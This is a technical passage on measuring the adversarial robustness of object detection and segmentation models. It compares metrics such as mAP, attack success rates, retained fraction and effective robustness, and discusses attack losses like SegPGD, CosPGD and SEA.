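Averaging over classes can hide an attack on one class. If an attack makes a detector with an AP of 56 for people miss every person, and the other 79 classes are unaffected, COCO mAP falls by only 56/80, or 0.7 points. An evaluation of attacks that target people, such as printed clothing patterns, therefore has to report the AP of the person class separately.

mAP can also understate an attack that affects all classes. Armory, a toolkit for testing models against attacks, publishes results for detectors on images from the driving simulator CARLA. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, the Robust DPatch attack lowered a camera-based detector's mAP on 20 street images from 79 to 72. The share of objects that disappeared doubled, from 16% to 32%, and the share found with the right class fell from 82% to 65%.

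mAP was 72 when the detector found only 65% of the objects, even though the AP of a single class can't be much higher than the share of its objects found. One possible reason is that mAP gives each class equal weight, however many objects it has. mAP may also include low-confidence boxes that the other rates leave out. Both effects would make the drop in mAP smaller than the rise in missed objects.

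In another Armory test, a different patch cut mAP from 90 to 50 on a detector that also receives depth data. The detector still found 75% of the objects with the right class, down from 94%, but false boxes rose from 1 to 22.55 per image and probably caused much of the mAP loss. In the earlier test, mAP fell by seven points while the number of vanished objects doubled. mAP therefore needs to be reported with other measures that separate missed objects from false boxes. Both tests used only 20 images, so they are better treated as illustrations than as measurements.

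### Measures that separate the failures

The missed-object rate, also called the false negative rate or disappearance rate, is the share of true objects that the detector fails to find. The mAP figures in the UBA results don't show this share. Papers differ on whether an object with the wrong label counts as missed. Armory reports misclassified objects separately, so its disappearance rate covers only objects with no matching box of any class.

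False positives per image is the number of false boxes divided by the number of images. Some papers on attacks that create false objects instead report a false positive rate, which Winter and colleagues define as the share of all predicted boxes that are false. When most boxes are already false, this rate barely rises as more are added. If an image has one correct box, an increase from 99 to 999 false boxes raises the rate only from 99% to 99.9%, but the number per image increases about tenfold.

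Both measures require a confidence cut-off, unlike mAP, which covers the whole ranking of detections. A lower cut-off finds more objects but also lets in more false boxes, so a missed-object rate is hard to interpret without its cut-off. An evaluator should therefore choose the cut-off on clean images, report it, and keep it fixed under attack, as a deployed system would.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the most common alternative to mAP, but papers define "success" in many ways:

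| Measure | The attack succeeds when | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| ASR as given by Cao and colleagues | no box counts as a true positive for the object | objects |
| ASR for vanishing, Dunnett and colleagues | the detector doesn't find the original class at an IoU of 0.5 | objects with a trigger |
| ASR for mislabelling, Dunnett and colleagues | the detector finds the attacker's chosen class at an IoU of 0.5 | objects with a trigger |
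| Fooling rate of EBAD, a mislabelling attack | the chosen object gets the attacker's label at an IoU above 0.3 | images |
| ASR of ShiftAttack | the object has no true positive, but does have a false positive with the same label and a valid IoU | objects |
| PASR, Cao and colleagues | no box touches at least one of the pedestrians | images |

Cao and colleagues proposed PASR, the practical attack success rate, to correct the exaggeration they found in mAP. Unlike ordinary ASR, PASR counts a pedestrian as removed only if the attack removes every box that overlaps them, and it counts the whole image as a successful attack if at least one pedestrian is removed. In an image with ten pedestrians, an attack that shifts all ten boxes to an IoU of 0.4 has an ASR of 100% and a PASR of 0%. An attack that removes every box overlapping one pedestrian and leaves the other nine pedestrians' boxes alone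 has an ASR of 10% and a PASR of 100%.

PASR suits the narrow question of whether a car could fail to detect someone. But it doesn't count false alarms, and any overlap, however small, counts as a detection. In a crowd, the box around one pedestrian could overlap the edge of another whom the detector missed, and both would count as detected.

ASR for mislabelling also doesn't measure whether the correct label is gone, because a detector can give the same object two labels. Dunnett and colleagues therefore added the true detection rate (TDR), the share of attacked objects that the detector still finds under their original class. An older backdoor, BadDet, had an ASR of 99.45% on FCOS but a TDR of 75.94%, so in most cases the model had added the attacker's label and kept the correct one. Dunnett and colleagues' own backdoor had nearly the same ASR and a TDR of 2.78%.

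The choice of ground truth also affects all these rates. Cao and colleagues note that evaluations of patch attacks usually use the detector's own predictions on clean images as the ground truth. The clean score is then perfect by construction, and objects that the detector missed before the attack don't count. A rate computed this way measures how much the attack changed the output, so it isn't comparable with one computed against human labels.

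TIDE, an error-analysis tool that Bolya, Foley, Hays and Hoffman published in 2020, gives a finer breakdown. It sorts errors into six types:

- **Classification:** the box fits an object but has the wrong class.
- **Localization:** the class is right, but the box overlaps the object too little.
- **Both:** the class is wrong and the overlap is too small.
- **Duplicate:** the box fits an object that a more confident box has already claimed.
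- **Background:** the box has almost no overlap with any object.
- **Missed:** no box finds the object, and no classification or localization error accounts for it.

TIDE then estimates how much AP would rise if each type of error were corrected. On attacked images, it would separate the cases that mAP mixes together. The fragments in Cao and colleagues' examples would mostly count as localization errors. UBA's extra boxes would count as duplicates, localization errors or background errors, depending on their overlap. Neither the fragments nor the extra boxes would count as missed objects.

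Winter and colleagues drew on this kind of error analysis for two simpler measures. APloc is mAP with all classes merged into one, so a correctly placed box counts even if its label is wrong. Dollar and Lin's code has a setting that ignores class labels in this way, though the limit of 100 boxes then applies to all classes together. The classification success ratio (CSR) takes the most confident box that fits each object and checks its class:

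$$\text{CSR}=\frac{\text{objects found with the right class}}{\text{all true objects}}.$$

Winter and colleagues present CSR as a measure of classification independent of localization failures, but the denominator contradicts this. If an attack erases 40 of 100 objects and leaves the labels of the rest correct, CSR falls to 60%, exactly as if it had relabelled 40 objects. Dividing by the number of objects that still have a well-fitting box would isolate the classification errors. With the published definition, CSR only becomes informative next to the other measures:

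| What the attack does | Missed-object rate (right class required) | False positives per image | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases an object | rises | unchanged | falls | falls |
| Changes an object's label | rises | rises | unchanged | falls |
| Shifts a box below the IoU threshold | rises | rises | falls | falls |
| Adds a confident false box to the background | unchanged | rises | falls | unchanged |

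In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, the mislabelling attack EBAD reduced one detector's CSR by 51.0% but its APloc by only 19.5%. Mislabelling can also lower APloc when a detector gives the same object two labels, because APloc counts the second box as a false positive even if it fits perfectly.

Counting missed objects and false boxes separately can also change how a defence is judged. In Armory's results on 20 overhead images, an undefended detector had an mAP of 43 under the Robust DPatch attack and a defended one had 40, which makes the defence look slightly harmful. The defended detector missed more objects than the undefended one (52% against 40%) but reported fewer false boxes per image (9.0 against 16.9). The same was true on clean images, where it missed 43% against 29% and reported 1.7 false boxes per image against 3.1. The defence seems mainly to have made the detector report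 fewer boxes, with or without an attack. A higher confidence cut-off on the undefended detector might have had much the same effect.

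## Robust score, absolute drop and relative drop

Testing a defence gives two scores for each model, the clean score C and the robust score R. Papers combine them in several ways:

$$\text{absolute drop}=C-R,\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{C-R}{C},\qquad \text{retained fraction}=\frac{R}{C}=1-\text{relative drop}.$$

The robust score measures how well the system performs under attack, and the absolute drop is the number of points it loses. The retained fraction is the share of clean performance that remains under attack. The HEART library's guide uses the difference between clean and robust performance as an indicator of a model's robustness. This works when the models being compared have similar clean scores, but adversarial training often changes the clean score a great deal.

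### When the measures disagree

The table compares two pairs of models by class-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues tested the first pair on PASCAL VOC at a budget of 8/255. Croce and colleagues tested the second on ADE20K, a harder dataset, at 4/255. Both models in the second pair are Segmenters, a transformer-based design, and differ only in the number of training epochs (passes through the training images).

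| Model | Clean | Robust | Absolute drop | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, PGD-AT on attacked images only | 24.31 | 5.37 | 18.94 | 22.1% |
| Croce and colleagues, "tiny" | 72.09 | 32.79 | 39.30 | 45.5% |
| Segmenter, 32 epochs | 26.0 | 14.2 | 11.8 | 54.6% |
| Segmenter, 128 epochs | 28.7 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 51.9% |

The tiny model scores higher under attack than the PSPNet does on clean images. Absolute drop still makes the PSPNet look about twice as robust, but its clean score is only 24 points, so it could not fall by more than that.

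The same effect can make a useless defence look helpful. In Halmosi and colleagues' study, the score of an ordinary PSPNet fell from 68.87 to 0.00 under attack, and the score of one trained with SegPGD-AT on half clean and half attacked images fell from 51.59 to 0.02. The second model's drop is 17 points smaller, almost entirely because its clean score is lower. The retained fraction is practically zero for both models, so it isn't misleading here.

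Of the two Segmenters, the longer-trained one scores higher both on clean images and under attack, yet the other has the smaller absolute drop and retains a larger fraction of its clean score. The longer-trained model's mIoU is also at least as high at 8/255 and 12/255, so these figures give no reason to prefer the model with the smaller drop.

Some algebra shows when such reversals happen. Suppose model A beats model B both on clean images and under attack, and let

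$$s=\frac{R_A-R_B}{C_A-C_B}$$

be the gain in robust score per point of gain in clean score. If s is greater than 1, every measure favours A. If s lies between B's retained fraction and 1, the absolute drop favours B while the robust score and the retained fraction favour A. If s is below B's retained fraction, only the robust score favours A. For the PASCAL VOC pair, s is 0.57 and the PSPNet's retained fraction is 0.22. For the Segmenters, s is 0.26 and the 32-epoch model's retained fraction is 0.55.

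If A instead has the lower clean score and the higher robust score, the measures always agree. They also agree when the clean scores are equal. In 2018, Arnab and colleagues reported the IoU Ratio, the fraction of mIoU retained under attack, because clean performance varied between models. They found that it usually ranked models in the same order as the IoU under attack, but none of their networks came from adversarial training and most had similar clean scores, which may explain the agreement.

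### A predictor with no drop at all

A program that ignores the image and labels every pixel in PASCAL VOC as background has a pixel accuracy of about 74%, the background's share of all pixels. Its IoU is also about 74% for background and zero for each of the other 20 classes, so its class-wise mIoU is 74%/21, or about 3.5%. No attack can change its output, so its absolute drop is zero and its retained fraction is 100%.

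The program gives a baseline for reading other results, though no real defence would work this way. Its 74% accuracy is higher than the 70.57% that Croce and colleagues' "small" model keeps under attack in Halmosi and colleagues' tests. The PSPNet in the table has little left under attack, since its robust mIoU of 5.37 is less than two points above the program's 3.5.

An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the constant predictor's score from both C and R before dividing. The PSPNet's retained fraction then falls from 22% to 9%, while the tiny model's falls only from 45% to 43%.

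The equivalent for detection is a detector that never returns a box. Its mAP is zero with or without an attack, so its absolute drop is zero and its retained fraction is 0/0. A detector that returns the same few boxes for every image might score slightly above zero and would retain 100% of that score under attack.

### Measures designed for natural corruptions

Research on bad weather and poor image quality has its own versions of these measures. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to test images at five levels of severity. They defined the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC) as

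$$\text{mPC}=\frac{\sum_{c,s}P_{c,s}}{N_c\,N_s},\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}},$$

where P is the dataset's usual metric (AP50 for PASCAL VOC, COCO mAP for COCO), N_c is the number of corruption types and N_s the number of severity levels. mPC is thus an averaged robust score and rPC an averaged retained fraction. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC, but ask for all three numbers so that readers can tell better clean performance from better resistance to corruption.

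Their results on COCO show why neither kind of drop is the obvious choice:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mPC | Absolute drop | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, largest ResNeXt-101 backbone | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |

With a stronger backbone, corruption still lowers the score by about 18 points, so the backbone makes almost no difference to robustness as measured by absolute drop, though it improves rPC. With a more sophisticated head, the part of the detector that turns features into boxes and classes, corruption still removes about half the clean score. The new head therefore makes no difference to rPC, but the detector is less robust by absolute drop. The bottom two detectors have almost the same clean score, so they rank in the same order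 on every measure, and the one with the stronger backbone is more robust.

*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) uses the same measures and warns that a detector with a higher mPC isn't necessarily more robust, because its performance may fall faster. It therefore treats a higher rPC as the sign of better robustness. But the two Segmenters show that a model can retain a higher fraction of its score and still have no practical advantage.

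For image classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the relative corruption error. For a corruption type c it is

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)},$$

where E is the error rate, s is the severity, and AlexNet is an older classifier that serves as the baseline. The numerator is an absolute drop summed over the severities. Dividing by AlexNet's drop adjusts for difficulty, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. A simpler version, the corruption error, doesn't subtract the clean error. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes both as basic metrics of the field.

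Mean corruption error and its relative version give different pictures of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 in image classification. Clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error from 100 to 76.7, but the relative version hardly changed. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer mistakes in general.

These measures only partly apply to attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is average performance over a set of corruptions, from adversarial robustness, which is performance under the worst small perturbation for the model. A mean suits weather, since a car drives through fog on some days and snow on others. But an attacker chooses whichever attack works best, and resisting the weak ones would still raise a model's average.

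Halmosi and colleagues' tests of a DDC-AT model on Cityscapes show how large this error can be. The model's image-wise mIoU averaged 8.6 over ten separate attacks, 17% of its clean score of 49.63, but was 0.02 when they kept the most damaging attack for each image. Evaluators can still use the retained fraction for attacks, but they should calculate it from the worst result at a given budget instead of a mean over attacks.

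Dividing results by a baseline model's drop also achieves little. A strong white-box attack reduces an undefended baseline's score to zero, so its drop equals its clean score regardless of how difficult the attack is for other models. Dividing every result by the same constant doesn't change the ranking.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took a different approach to unequal clean scores. They give the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy on a harder test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the harder set, but a more accurate model would be expected to do so anyway. They therefore asked whether a model beats what its clean score predicts:

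$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder set, and β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ usually reach on the harder set. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, after rescaling both axes. They call ρ the effective robustness, which is zero for a model on the line.

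A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice, because a defence might lower both accuracies but lower acc₂ by less than expected. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the defended model's acc₂ minus the acc₂ of the same model without the defence. This is a different measure from the relative drop, despite the similar name.

They consider a defence useful only if its effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, but the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points. Adversarial training had made accuracy fall less than expected on the hardest frames, yet the undefended models still classified more of those frames correctly.

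In 2023, Mao, Chen and colleagues, in *COCO-O*, adapted effective robustness to detectors. COCO-O contains 6,782 images of COCO's object classes in unusual forms, including sketches, cartoons, tattoos and bad weather. Using 11 classic detectors, Mao and colleagues found that the mAP on these images is typically about 0.45 times the ordinary COCO mAP, so they define

$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}}-0.45\times\text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}.$$

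Because this line passes through zero, a detector has positive effective robustness exactly when it retains more than 45% of its clean mAP.

Mao and colleagues included RobustDet, an adversarially trained detector, and its undefended baseline, SSD. SSD fell from 42.0 on ordinary images to 18.7 on COCO-O, and RobustDet fell from 31.0 to 13.7. RobustDet's absolute drop is six points smaller, but its score on COCO-O is five points lower. Its effective robustness is −0.28, against −0.18 for SSD. Mao and colleagues conclude that defending against attacks also reduced the ability to generalise to unfamiliar images. But the detectors' nearly equal effective robustness suggests the narrower conclusion that almost all of RobustDet's deficit on COCO-O goes with its deficit on ordinary images.

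These applications concern natural shifts, and the method depends on ordinary models responding to them in a regular way. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that for such shifts, training on more of the same kind of data raises accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the models move along the line.

Taori and colleagues also calculated effective robustness under PGD, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255. At larger budgets the line becomes uninformative. All the ordinary segmentation models in Halmosi and colleagues' main results score 0.00 at 8/255, so β is zero and effective robustness equals the robust score.

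Among adversarially trained models, the clean score can be a very poor predictor of the robust score. Croce and colleagues trained two models on ADE20K that differed only in whether they started from an ordinary or a robust backbone. Their clean mIoUs were 36.4 and 34.7, but their robust scores at 4/255 were 0.0 and 15.1. An evaluator could still fit a trend to many adversarially trained models and check whether a new defence beats the usual trade-off between clean and robust performance, but all the models would have to be tested on the same dataset with equally thorough attacks.

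### Curves of score against budget

All the measures so far compare the clean score with either the score at one budget or an average. The HEART library's guide recommends reporting performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the perturbation or the number of queries to the model. For the attacks discussed here, this means plotting the robust score against ε, with the clean score at ε = 0.

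Two of Croce and colleagues' models on ADE20K show what a single budget can hide. Both start from a robust backbone. One trained for 128 epochs with two attack steps per image, the other for 32 epochs with five:

| mIoU at a budget of | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 128 epochs | 34.7 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 steps, 32 epochs | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The curves cross between 4/255 and 8/255, so a paper that tested only at 4/255 would rank the first model higher by robust score, while one that tested only at 8/255 would rank the second higher. The ranking by average score also depends on whether the clean score is included. The first model averages 12.9 and the second 11.1 with the clean score, but 5.7 and 6.4 without it. A single average is useful only if the evaluator can justify the range of budgets and the weight given to each one.

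Models can also be compared by the budget an attacker needs to remove half of the clean score. For an ordinary model that Croce and colleagues tested on PASCAL VOC, this budget is slightly less than 0.25/255, where mIoU has already fallen from 77.2 to 36.9. Their robust model of the same design falls from 75.9 to 64.9 at 4/255 and 34.6 at 8/255. If the curve is roughly straight between those points, halving its score takes a budget of about 7.6/255, roughly thirty times as large. This comparison works even at budgets where the ordinary model's score is already near zero, but it needs measurements at very small budgets.

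The shape of the curve also helps check the attack. Every perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so the score under the worst possible attack can't rise as the budget grows. If the measured score rises, the attack missed perturbations at the larger budget that it had found at the smaller one. A curve that levels off well above zero is also suspicious, unless the model behaves like the constant predictor. Croce and colleagues took it as evidence of usable gradients that their models' accuracy fell to zero at large budgets.

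### An uncertainty interval for a drop

A drop also depends on which images are in the test set. For classifiers, Taori and colleagues gave each accuracy a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. That interval doesn't work for class-wise mIoU or mAP, which are not proportions of images. Both metrics pool results over the whole test set, so they also have no per-image scores from which to compute a standard error.

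Bootstrapping, which means recalculating a score on many random resamples of the data, avoids this problem. For a drop, the procedure is as follows:

1. **Save the results for each image.** Run the model once on the clean and once on the attacked version of all N test images. For mIoU, save each class's true positives, false positives and false negatives. For mAP, save the confidence of each box, whether it matched an object at each IoU threshold, and the number of true objects.
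2. **Draw a resample.** Pick N images at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. **Calculate both scores.** Use the same draw for the clean score and the robust score, and subtract one from the other.
4. **Repeat.** After 1,000 or more draws, the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The attack is by far the slowest part, and it runs only once. For mAP, box matching also needs to run only once because it happens within each image, but the code has to pool and sort the boxes again for every draw.

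Using the same draw for both scores matters because an image that is difficult when clean is often difficult under attack as well. The variance of the drop is

$$\text{Var}(C-R)=\text{Var}(C)+\text{Var}(R)-2\,\text{Cov}(C,R).$$

If the clean score has a standard error of 1.0 points, the robust score has one of 1.2, and their correlation is 0.6, the standard error of the drop is 1.0. Drawing images separately for the two scores would ignore the correlation and give 1.56, which makes the interval more than 50% too wide. Using the same draw of images for both scores also guarantees that they refer to the same true objects. If a rare class is missing from a draw, the code should leave it out of both scores.

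The same procedure gives intervals for the retained fraction and for comparisons between models. To compare two defences, the evaluator computes all four scores on each draw and records the difference between the two drops. The 0.7-point difference between the two Segmenters' robust scores needs this kind of check before anyone treats it as real. If the test images come in groups, such as frames from the same drive, each draw should pick whole groups. Near-identical frames add little new information, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

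The bootstrap interval measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Retraining the model with a different random seed could change the drop more than choosing different images would, and measuring that effect requires several training runs. The interval also doesn't account for a weak attack. If a stronger attack would have lowered the robust score by another ten points, the reported drop is too small, but the interval around it can still be narrow.

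## How the choice of attack changes the measured robustness of segmentation models

The UPerNet segmentation model that Croce and colleagues trained for PASCAL VOC has a clean mIoU of 75.9. At a budget of 12/255, its mIoU is 26.4 under the CosPGD attack, 15.8 under SegPGD and 5.5 under SEA. For the same model, images and budget, the absolute drop is about 50, 60 or 70 points depending on the attack. All three attacks are meant to improve on ordinary PGD, which devotes much of its optimization to pixels the model already misclassifies.

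### Why ordinary PGD is weak here

PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all pixels. For one pixel this loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the true class y. The model computes its probabilities from one raw score u_k per class, and the gradient of the loss with respect to these scores is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y].$$

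The gradient gets longer as p_y falls. If all the remaining probability goes to a single wrong class, its length is √2(1 − p_y). A correctly labelled pixel with p_y = 0.9 has a gradient of length 0.14, and a wrongly labelled pixel with p_y = 0.01 has one of length 1.40. The wrong pixel has about ten times as much influence on the next step, although pushing it further changes neither pixel accuracy nor mIoU. A classifier makes only one prediction per image, so the attack has succeeded once that prediction is wrong.

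In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, a common segmentation architecture, and found that pixels that were already misclassified supplied most of the total loss. The loss is therefore a poor guide to an attack's progress, so they tracked the share of misclassified pixels instead.

PGD can still flip the remaining pixels, but it needs many steps. Gu and colleagues attacked five adversarially trained PSPNets on PASCAL VOC at a budget of 8/255 and obtained these mIoUs:

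| Training method | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 75.89 | 28.46 | 19.03 | 14.30 | 10.51 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 74.51 | 20.04 | 17.34 | 15.84 | 13.89 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.38 | 26.60 | 20.69 | 17.19 | 14.49 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 74.99 | 21.79 | 19.39 | 17.99 | 16.97 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.45 | 25.73 | 22.05 | 20.61 | 19.23 |

DDC-AT has the highest score of the five after 10 attack steps but the lowest after 100. A short attack can therefore misrank defences as well as overstate their robustness.

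### Giving the right pixels more weight

SegPGD splits the pixels at each step into those the model still labels correctly and those it already gets wrong. It multiplies the loss of the correct pixels by 1 − λ and that of the wrong pixels by λ, with

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

at step t of T. In a 100-step attack, the wrong pixels have no weight at the first step, a quarter of the weight at step 51, and almost half at the end.

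Throughout its attack, DAG (2017) ignores pixels that the model already misclassifies. Gu and colleagues found that this works less well than giving those pixels a rising weight, because pixels that the attack has already flipped can return to their correct labels if it ignores them. They also tried fixed weights and two other rising schedules. The rising schedules all worked about equally well, so the exact formula for the increase matters little.

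*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2024) replaces the split with a gradual weight. It maps each of a pixel's class scores to a value between 0 and 1. The weight is the cosine similarity between these values and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the first of three classes is the true one, values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.97. With values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the pixel is confidently misclassified and its weight is 0.11.

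Croce and colleagues proposed three further losses. One is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here the model's prediction p and the true label e_y:

$$L_{\text{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+e_y).$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older measure of the same kind. Croce and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss vanishes as p_y approaches zero. Their derivation can be rearranged to show that it equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ p_y ln(1 + 1/p_y). When a single wrong class has the remaining probability, the two gradients have these lengths:

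| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.03 |

PGD uses the sign of the summed gradient, so only comparisons within a column matter. Under the JS loss, pixels near the decision boundary have the most influence and confidently wrong pixels have very little. This would be a flaw when attacking a classifier, because the attack could hardly change a very confident wrong prediction.

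The other two losses use a mask. Masked cross-entropy (MCE) counts only the pixels that the model still labels correctly, so pixels that the attack has already flipped may return to the correct label. Its class-balanced form, MCE-Bal, also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images, so pixels of rare classes count more.

Croce and colleagues compared their losses with SegPGD and CosPGD in 18 combinations of model and budget, with 300 steps per attack. For pixel accuracy, MCE was the best single attack in 11 cases, mostly at larger budgets, and JS was best in the other 7. They conjecture that at large budgets the flipped pixels lie too far from the decision boundary to flip back, so the loss can safely ignore them. For mIoU, MCE-Bal was best in 15 cases. The strongest attack can therefore depend on the metric. On the UPerNet at 12/255, MCE cut pixel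 accuracy to 31.5 and mIoU to 10.3, while MCE-Bal cut them to 36.9 and 6.7.

Published results conflict on whether CosPGD is stronger than SegPGD. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD beat PGD and SegPGD at every budget and number of steps on SegFormer, a transformer-based model. In tests by Croce and colleagues, SegPGD was at least as strong as CosPGD in all 18 cases. Croce and colleagues wrote their own versions of both attacks, because neither paper came with code, and chose the step sizes with a small search. For these two attacks, they also kept the step with the highest loss on each image, which may not be the step with the most wrong pixels. The difference may come from the models, the settings or the code, so it remains uncertain which attack is stronger.

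### An upper bound that splits mIoU into images

MCE-Bal works well against mIoU because it lowers an upper bound on it. Attacking class-wise mIoU directly is impractical, since the IoU of a class depends on the predictions in every test image. Croce and colleagues get around this by dropping the false positives from the denominator. With M_c as the number of pixels that truly belong to class c in the test set,

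$$\text{IoU}_c=\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}\le\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c}=\frac{TP_c}{M_c}.$$

Averaging over the C classes and splitting the true positives by image n gives

$$\text{mIoU}\le\frac1C\sum_{c}\frac{TP_c}{M_c}=\sum_{n}\left(\frac1C\sum_{c}\frac{TP_{cn}}{M_c}\right).$$

The attack can't change M_c, which depends only on the true labels, so each correct pixel of class c adds a fixed 1/(C·M_c) to the bound, whatever happens in the other images. The bound is a sum with one term per image, and an attack can lower each term separately. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training set so that the attack uses no information about the test set as a whole.

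The bound is the older class-by-class pixel accuracy, which does not count false positives, and this also limits the attack. In the earlier example of 900 road pixels and 100 person pixels, relabelling 50 road pixels as person lowers mIoU to 80.6 but the bound only to 97.2. MCE-Bal does not favour "person" over any other wrong label for those pixels, although this choice lowers mIoU more than spreading them over other large classes would. An attack that also selected which wrong label each pixel receives might lower mIoU further.

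### Shrinking the budget during the attack

The attacks sometimes got stuck whatever the loss, even though the models had usable gradients. Croce and colleagues therefore start the search with too large a budget and then shrink it. For a final budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, the schedule is:

1. Run 90 steps with a budget of 16/255.
2. Clip the perturbation to 12/255 and run another 90 steps.
3. Clip it to 8/255 and run the last 120 steps.

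The final perturbation stays within the stated budget, so the threat model is unchanged. Each stage uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size according to its progress. On the robust UPerNet, this schedule beat both 300 steps at a constant budget and three restarts of 100 steps each for almost every loss tested. The gains were largest at 12/255.

SEA, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack, runs this procedure once with each of JS, MCE and MCE-Bal and combines the worst results. These are some of the mIoUs that Croce and colleagues obtained:

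| Model and budget | Clean | CosPGD | SegPGD | MCE-Bal alone | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 0.5/255 | 77.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Robust UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 4/255 | 75.9 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| Robust UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | 75.9 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| Robust UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 12/255 | 75.9 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Robust Segmenter, ADE20K, 8/255 | 28.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

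For the robust UPerNet, the choice of attack hardly matters at 4/255, the budget used in its training. SegPGD is 0.1 points stronger than SEA at that budget. At 12/255, three times the training budget, SEA lowers the score 20.9 points further than CosPGD does.

SEA's extra steps (900 in total, against 300 for SegPGD) explain little of the difference between the two attacks, because MCE-Bal alone, with 300 steps, accounts for nine of the ten points between them at 12/255. It is less clear how much of this comes from the loss, because MCE-Bal also benefited from APGD and the shrinking budget, while SegPGD ran with plain PGD.

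SEA's results are stable. Three runs with different random starting points gave an mIoU of 34.6 at 8/255 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and raising the number of steps per loss from 300 to 500 lowered the score by only about 0.1. This shows that SEA would gain little from more computation, but a different kind of attack could still lower the score further.

### Choosing the worst attack for each image

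Combining several attacks is easy for pixel accuracy. If all images have the same size, the accuracy over the test set is the average of the per-image accuracies, so keeping the attack that gives the lowest accuracy on each image gives the lowest test-set accuracy possible with those attacks.

Class-wise mIoU doesn't split up this way. Suppose an image contains a car of 10,000 pixels and a bird of 100, and the rest of the test set contains another 10,000 pixels of each class, all correctly labelled. Attack A leaves 90% of this car and none of this bird correct, while attack B leaves 20% of the car and 90% of the bird correct. Ignoring false positives, the mean IoU within the image is 45% under A and 55% under B, so A looks more damaging. Over the whole test set, however, the mean IoU is 97% under A and 80% under B, because this bird makes up only about 1% of the pixels in its class.

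The best choice for one image also depends on the choices for all the others. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC, there are 3^1449 combinations, a number with 692 digits. Croce and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which makes one improvement at a time:

1. Run every attack on every image and save the true positives, false positives and false negatives of each class.
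2. Compute the mIoU over the whole test set for each attack alone, and assign the attack with the lowest score to all images.
3. Put the images in random order. For each one, check whether switching to another attack would lower the mIoU over the whole test set, and switch if it would.
4. Repeat step 3 until a complete round brings no improvement.

The search usually takes five to ten rounds and almost no compute, because it only adds and subtracts saved counts. It can stop at a combination whose score no single switch would lower, even if another combination scores lower, so the result is still an upper bound. The final score can't be higher than that of the strongest single attack, because the search starts from that attack.

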